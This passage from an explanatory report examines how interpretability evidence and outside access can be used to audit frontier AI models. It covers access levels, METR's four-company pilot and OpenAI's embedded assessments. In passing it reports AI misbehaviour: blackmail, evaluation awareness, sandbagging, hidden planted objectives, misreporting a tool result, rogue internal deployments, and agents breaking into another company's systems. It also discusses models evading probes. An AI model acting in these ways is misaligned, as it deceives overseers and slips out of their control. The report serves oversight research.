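Google has published a different kind of evidence with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Researchers can download these SAEs instead of using computing time to train their own. Chanin, for example, used one of them to measure the noise in SAE benchmarks. Such work can show how often a method gives false alarms, how much its results vary between layers, and whether a simpler method does as well.

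Research on Gemma can't show what is inside Gemini. A feature that researchers find in Gemma is a reason to look for something similar in Gemini, but the models differ in size and training, and only Google can check. Findings about evaluation awareness are especially hard to extrapolate, because a small model may seldom recognise tests, and a method that finds no awareness in it might have had little to find. Failures are more informative, because if a tool regularly gives wrong results on Gemma, Google would need a good reason to trust it on Gemini.

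The gap is much smaller when people use the open-weight model itself. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a study by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that included a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron-level units he examined had one main function. Thezvi cautions against reading this as a jump from earlier, much lower estimates, because the measurements weren't comparable. But other researchers can check the claim on the same weights without Alibaba's permission. They can also check claims about Meta's Llama models without Meta's permission.

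Even within one company, results may not carry over between versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA trained on one fine-tuned version of Claude seemed to work well on others, but they didn't study this carefully. The same uncertainty applies to the Mythos 5.1 analysis, which used activations from a snapshot that Anthropic didn't release.

### What developers choose to publish

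A developer decides which tools to use, which transcripts to examine, and which results to publish and when. These choices don't always make the company look good. Anthropic started its search for problems in Mythos 5.1 with transcripts that had already caused concern, which would tend to make the model look worse. It also published the experiment in which blackmail returned. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

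A company that admits some problems may still have left things out. Cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A rate of 43 per cent could mean that the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, that it behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real, or that it makes choices with no bearing on safety. The omission matters because Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows one way to investigate the effect of awareness on behaviour.

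Comparisons can be selective too. Thezvi criticises Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A developer presenting white-box evidence can also choose which layers, tokens and descriptions to show. A reader who sees one striking description can't tell how many dull or contradictory ones the researchers left out.

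Some disclosures are less useful because they come late. The detailed Opus 4.6 paper came out three months after the model's release, so early customers couldn't use it to decide how far to trust the safety tests. Anthropic has since included NLA findings in system cards, which makes them available sooner, but the Mythos 5.1 card describes the method in much less detail than the paper does.

A card that reports no hidden goals also provides limited reassurance, because a single search can easily miss one. In Anthropic's auditing game, investigators with an NLA but no training data found the planted objective only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent without an NLA.

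Some findings can be confirmed without trusting the NLA, which is a reason to publish this evidence despite the tool's flaws. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which the company could then fix.

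White-box evidence can also make a behaviour look less sinister. In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like an attempt to mislead the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Tracing the influence of SAE features on the answer also supported this explanation. The model still misreported the tool's result, but the evidence didn't suggest that it had planned to deceive anyone.

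It's harder to show that findings like these have changed a release decision. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic drew on interpretability research, along with monitoring, transcript reviews and outside tests, when it assessed the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Outsiders can't tell how much the interpretability research contributed to that assessment. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but that explanation doesn't show that evidence from activations played a part.

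## What outside assessors are allowed to see

Outsiders can check a developer's findings about the inside of a closed model only if the developer gives them access. That access can range from a chat window to the training code, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it and combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

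| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs, written chain of thought, training checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, an off switch for safety filters | System prompt, excluded training topics, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on custom data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Inference settings, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
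| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an assessor can measure a model's output. The version without harmlessness training helps the assessor tell whether the model is unable to do a task or has been trained to refuse it, but Charnock and colleagues expect assessors at this level to find mainly obvious problems.

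AL2 makes some measurements much more precise. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An assessor who can only sample would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the assessor can calculate the answer's probability by feeding it to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, though this covers only one exact wording. Fine-tuning can also bring out hidden abilities, as it did in the UK sandbagging game.

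AL3 adds the evidence that interpretability methods need. However, Charnock and colleagues list observing activations as a form of grey-box access, but leave it out of their AL2. A developer that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean access with or without activations. Separate levels for reading activations and for changing them would be clearer.

A developer can give an assessor white-box access without handing over its weights, either by running the assessor's analysis on its own servers or by inviting the assessor to its offices. But according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models by January 2026.

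### Which methods need which access

Methods for studying representations need very different amounts of access. The last column of this table gives the first access level that is sufficient for each method.

| Method | What the assessor needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations, reading the chain of thought | Text | AL1 |
| Prefilling, plain text completion | Text without the fixed chat format | Not listed |
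| Training a model out of sandbagging | Fine-tuning | AL2 |
| Similarity scores, probes, SAEs | Reading activations | AL3 |
| Steering, activation patching, stitching | Changing activations during a run | AL3 |
| Attribution patching, the Jacobian lens | Gradients | AL3 |
| Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Activations and trainable copies of the model | AL3 |
| Following a feature through training | Activations from several checkpoints | AL3 |
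| Comparison with an untrained copy | The model's architecture | Not listed |

A developer could strengthen text-only audits at little extra risk by allowing prefilling and plain text completion, which the best tools in AuditBench relied on.

An untrained copy of the model is one of the better controls for similarity scores and SAEs, but it is harder for outside assessors to get. To run this control independently, they would need details of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues consider such details sensitive, and warn that evaluators might work out a model's width from its log-probabilities. The developer could run the control itself and share only the result.

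Time matters more for white-box methods because assessors may first have to build tools, such as an NLA, for the model under test. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A developer could save time by lending assessors its own tools, but the assessors would then have to test those tools, for example on models with planted behaviours.

### What the EU code requires

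The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods can all count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

On their reading, a signatory must at least provide black-box access, including the chain of thought, and allow 20 business days for most evaluations. If the risk warrants it, the signatory must also provide documents and data, such as the model specification, the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results. A company may also provide activations to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging, but it can reach AL1 without doing so.

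The minimum duties therefore concern text, documents and behavioural tests, not model internals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The standard could also rise without any change to the code's text. Charnock and colleagues place AL3 beyond the state of the art partly because nobody outside the companies had tried it on a closed model. If outside evaluators start to use activations routinely, it will be harder to argue that such access is still experimental.

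They also cite AEF-1, a standard that calls for enough technical access to assess whatever characteristics are under evaluation. The access an assessor needs therefore depends on the claim. For example, text may be enough to report that a model answers questions about pathogens, but an assessor needs activations to report that a model doesn't internally recognise a safety test.

### METR's pilot with four developers

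METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, examined four developers in a single exercise in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The process had these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company also provided non-public information about those models' abilities, about how it used and monitored AI internally, and about its pace of progress.
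3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust.

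The executive summary lists the evidence from the companies as model access with chains of thought and internal information, which an assessor can use without white-box tools. The summary doesn't mention activations, which might have helped most with the question of motive, because a model can leave a suspicion or an aim out of its written reasoning.

The terms also limit what readers can infer from the public report. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved a disclosure, so a company with alarming results could have left and the report would have covered only the others. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

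METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. So although it examined four developers using the same process, readers can't tell from the public report which developer's models are safer. METR is unusually open about these compromises, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's general description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the task, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

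thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the descriptions of each assessment, which differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, some staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors missed | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
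| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models and evaluations, transcripts, safety documents, some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

In these descriptions, only Goodfire's task explicitly involves model internals. METR can sample from checkpoints, which means reading the text they produce. Apollo also receives checkpoints, but this could mean permission to prompt them or to read their activations. Charnock and colleagues class access to checkpoints as black-box, so the word "checkpoint" alone doesn't establish which kind of access Apollo has.

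Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether evaluations can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not solely because it is unfavourable.

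Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, even of the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions of outside access. Starting in early December, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It controls its report, but OpenAI can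 request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, although much of the value of working inside a company comes from seeing those models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them.

METR's agreement with OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities, but only within the one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for such work, though companies have given it model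 access and tokens.

The Apollo and Transluce agreements allow more time than the 20 business days that separate AL3 from the lower levels. But Transluce's published terms for model access look more like AL1 with extra documents and transcripts, a difference that a single label such as "deep access" hides.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. That is sensible for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that customers could use to decide how far to trust a model they already have.

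### Goodfire's work on training runs

According to Goodfire's announcement, as summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, the work focuses on "model forensics". Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internal computations during training to look for known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. Their access includes internal signals from the training process.

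These signals presumably include activations. If so, Goodfire will have at least part of AL3 and will use it on closed models while they are still in training. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has explained what "deep access" means. The term could cover every layer of every checkpoint, or a few measurements that OpenAI has selected.

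Goodfire's earlier work gives some idea of what it might do. Its *Our Series B* describes a platform that researchers use to study models and data, change a model's behaviour, and monitor models in use. In September 2026, Ai2, an institute that develops open models, reported that Goodfire had used the institute's training tools and data to predict how training would change a model. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Other researchers can repeat this kind of work because Ai2's materials are open, but they can't do so with OpenAI's training data.

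White-box tools are well suited to studying a training run because successive checkpoints develop from the same weights, so their coordinates mostly line up, unlike those of separately trained models. If researchers applied a deception probe to 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and its average output jumped between the 60th and the 61st, they could search for the cause in about 1 per cent of the run. The jump might also come from a change in how the model encodes deception, so they should train a new probe on the later checkpoint and check for a matching change in the model's behaviour.

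Goodfire's two jobs, finding problems and helping to fix them, can conflict. If OpenAI changes a model until Goodfire's probe stops flagging an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour may be gone, or the model may now encode it in a way the probe misses. Goodfire can't tell which has happened by using the same probe. It could keep some of its probes and test prompts out of the repair process and use them only for the final assessment.

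The publication terms also suit an adviser better than an inspector. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish some as the work progresses. thezvi remarks that this resembles contract work. These terms don't make the work less useful for safety, since OpenAI could fix a problem before any public report would have led to a fix. But readers won't know which findings stayed private, so they can't treat a few published successes as an assessment of the models.

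Goodfire also has commercial ties to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company. According to IT之家, Goodfire's leaders thought it would be worth more as an independent company that sells to several developers. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* confirms that Anthropic is an investor.

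A supplier to several developers has a reason not to embarrass any of them. But it might also be able to run the same tools inside two companies, which a comparison of their models requires. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk that an evaluator working for rivals could unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to the other.

### The gap from employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Critics consider the November agreements a retreat from that promise. One critic, thezvi, points to short pilots, no access to Slack, and limits on which staff the assessors can talk to. He adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also say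 the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but only two of the assessors seem to have permission for them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

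OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. It doesn't claim in these replies to have given assessors employee-level access.

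The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots still give assessors more than many earlier evaluations did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, the outside investigators had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. With four months, Apollo's researchers should be able to read more of the evidence themselves.

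To gather evidence about representations, assessors need the freedom to run experiments more than they need access to Slack. In October, METR argued that outside evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. An employee who studies representations can save activations, train a new probe and steer a model on the same day. An assessor who has to request each measurement would struggle to follow up an unexpected result.

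Anthropic made its pledge first, and it had some experience of embedded work. One of its staff had started an embedded red-teaming exercise with METR, which used the findings in its report on the four companies. But Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As stated, Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access goes further than OpenAI's pilots. To compare what the two companies actually allow, outsiders would need Anthropic's written terms on the same points: models, activations, staff, redactions and publication.

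### What a common protocol would have to fix

Even unlimited access wouldn't make results from two companies comparable unless the assessors did the same thing in both. A common protocol would have to cover at least these choices:

- Inputs. Both models need the same texts, and the assessors should keep them secret until the test so that nobody can train on them. Recording the activation at the end of each text avoids the problem of matching tokens within it. The texts also have to include the situations of interest, such as suspected triggers.
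- Layers. Assessors should choose relative depths before they see any results, or correct for picking the best-matching pair.
- Controls. The protocol should require shuffled baselines, untrained copies and detection rates for planted behaviours.
- Strength of interventions. Adding a vector of length 10 is a strong push in a model whose activations have length 20, but a weak one if they have length 1,000. The protocol should set the strength relative to the typical activation.
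- Model version. The weights, numerical precision, system prompt and safety filters should match those of the product. Developers could register a hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did.
- Reporting rules. Developers should agree to publication before they know the results. If ten took the test and the three with the worst results withheld them, the published average would improve without any change to the models.

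Transluce plans to publish the requests that OpenAI declines. This would be a useful rule for all such assessments because it would help readers distinguish methods that found nothing from methods the assessor wasn't allowed to use.

### Sharing only the inner products

Developers may refuse to release activations even under a common protocol. They could instead share the matrix of inner products between a model's representations of the inputs, which is all that CKA needs from each model. The reasoning below about this option does not come from a published proposal.

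1. An assessor sends the same $n$ texts to two developers.
2. Each developer runs its model and stacks the activations from an agreed layer into a table, $X$ for one and $Y$ for the other.
3. The developers send the assessor only $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$.
4. The assessor centres both matrices and computes CKA.
5. To find the chance level, the assessor puts the rows and columns of $L$ into the same random order, computes CKA again, and repeats this many times. This is equivalent to shuffling the texts.

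The assessor receives no weights or activations. The assessor can also use the matrices to compute nearest-neighbour overlap and RSA, because the squared distance between texts $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$.

The assessor could even train probes. The weights of a standard regularised linear probe are a weighted sum of its training activations, $w=\sum_j \alpha_j x_j$. Apart from a constant, its output for text $i$ is

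$$w\cdot x_i=\sum_j \alpha_j K_{ij}$$

which depends only on the matrix. If the texts included both safety tests and ordinary requests, an assessor could check whether a model's activations separate them. Steering and patching would remain impossible, because they require changing the model's activations during a run.

The matrix $K$ supports many measurements, but it also reveals a lot about the activations. The recipient can factor it as $K=V\Lambda V^\top$ and compute the table $V\Lambda^{1/2}$, which has exactly the same inner products as $X$. This table is $X$ in rotated coordinates, apart from any columns of zeros. The recipient couldn't insert these vectors into the original model without knowing the rotation, but would have the full geometry of the activations for those texts. A rival could try to train its own model to reproduce that geometry.

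The matrix can also reveal a model's width. The number of non-zero eigenvalues of $K$ can't exceed the width, and usually equals it when there are more texts than neurons. A developer could hide the width by allowing fewer texts, but this would raise CKA's chance level. If developers sent the matrices to a neutral assessor who published only the scores, only that assessor would see what the matrices reveal.

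Proving where a matrix came from is harder. A developer could submit a valid matrix computed from an earlier snapshot or a different model. To check, the assessor could visit, choose 60 of the texts at random, watch the model process them, and compare the new inner products with the submitted ones. If the developer had altered the activations for 5 per cent of a large set of texts, the chance that the sample included none of them would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 5 per cent.

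This check would show that the matrix came from the model in the room, but not that customers use the same model. The assessor could compare the inspected model's answers with those of the public service, but system prompts, filters and random sampling would complicate the comparison, and matching answers wouldn't prove that the representations match. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular set of weights produced the matrix, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues mention such proofs as a way to give evaluators deeper access, but think that privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently first.

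Developers could release even less by each comparing their own model with the same open-weight model and publishing only the CKA score. CKA is a cosine, so these scores limit how different two closed models can be. If both score 0.8, each is at an angle of about 37 degrees to the open-weight model, so the angle between them is at most 74 degrees and their CKA is at least 0.28. If both score 0.95, their CKA is at least about 0.80. These limits apply to raw scores, so even two scores of 0.95 would need a check against shuffled texts.
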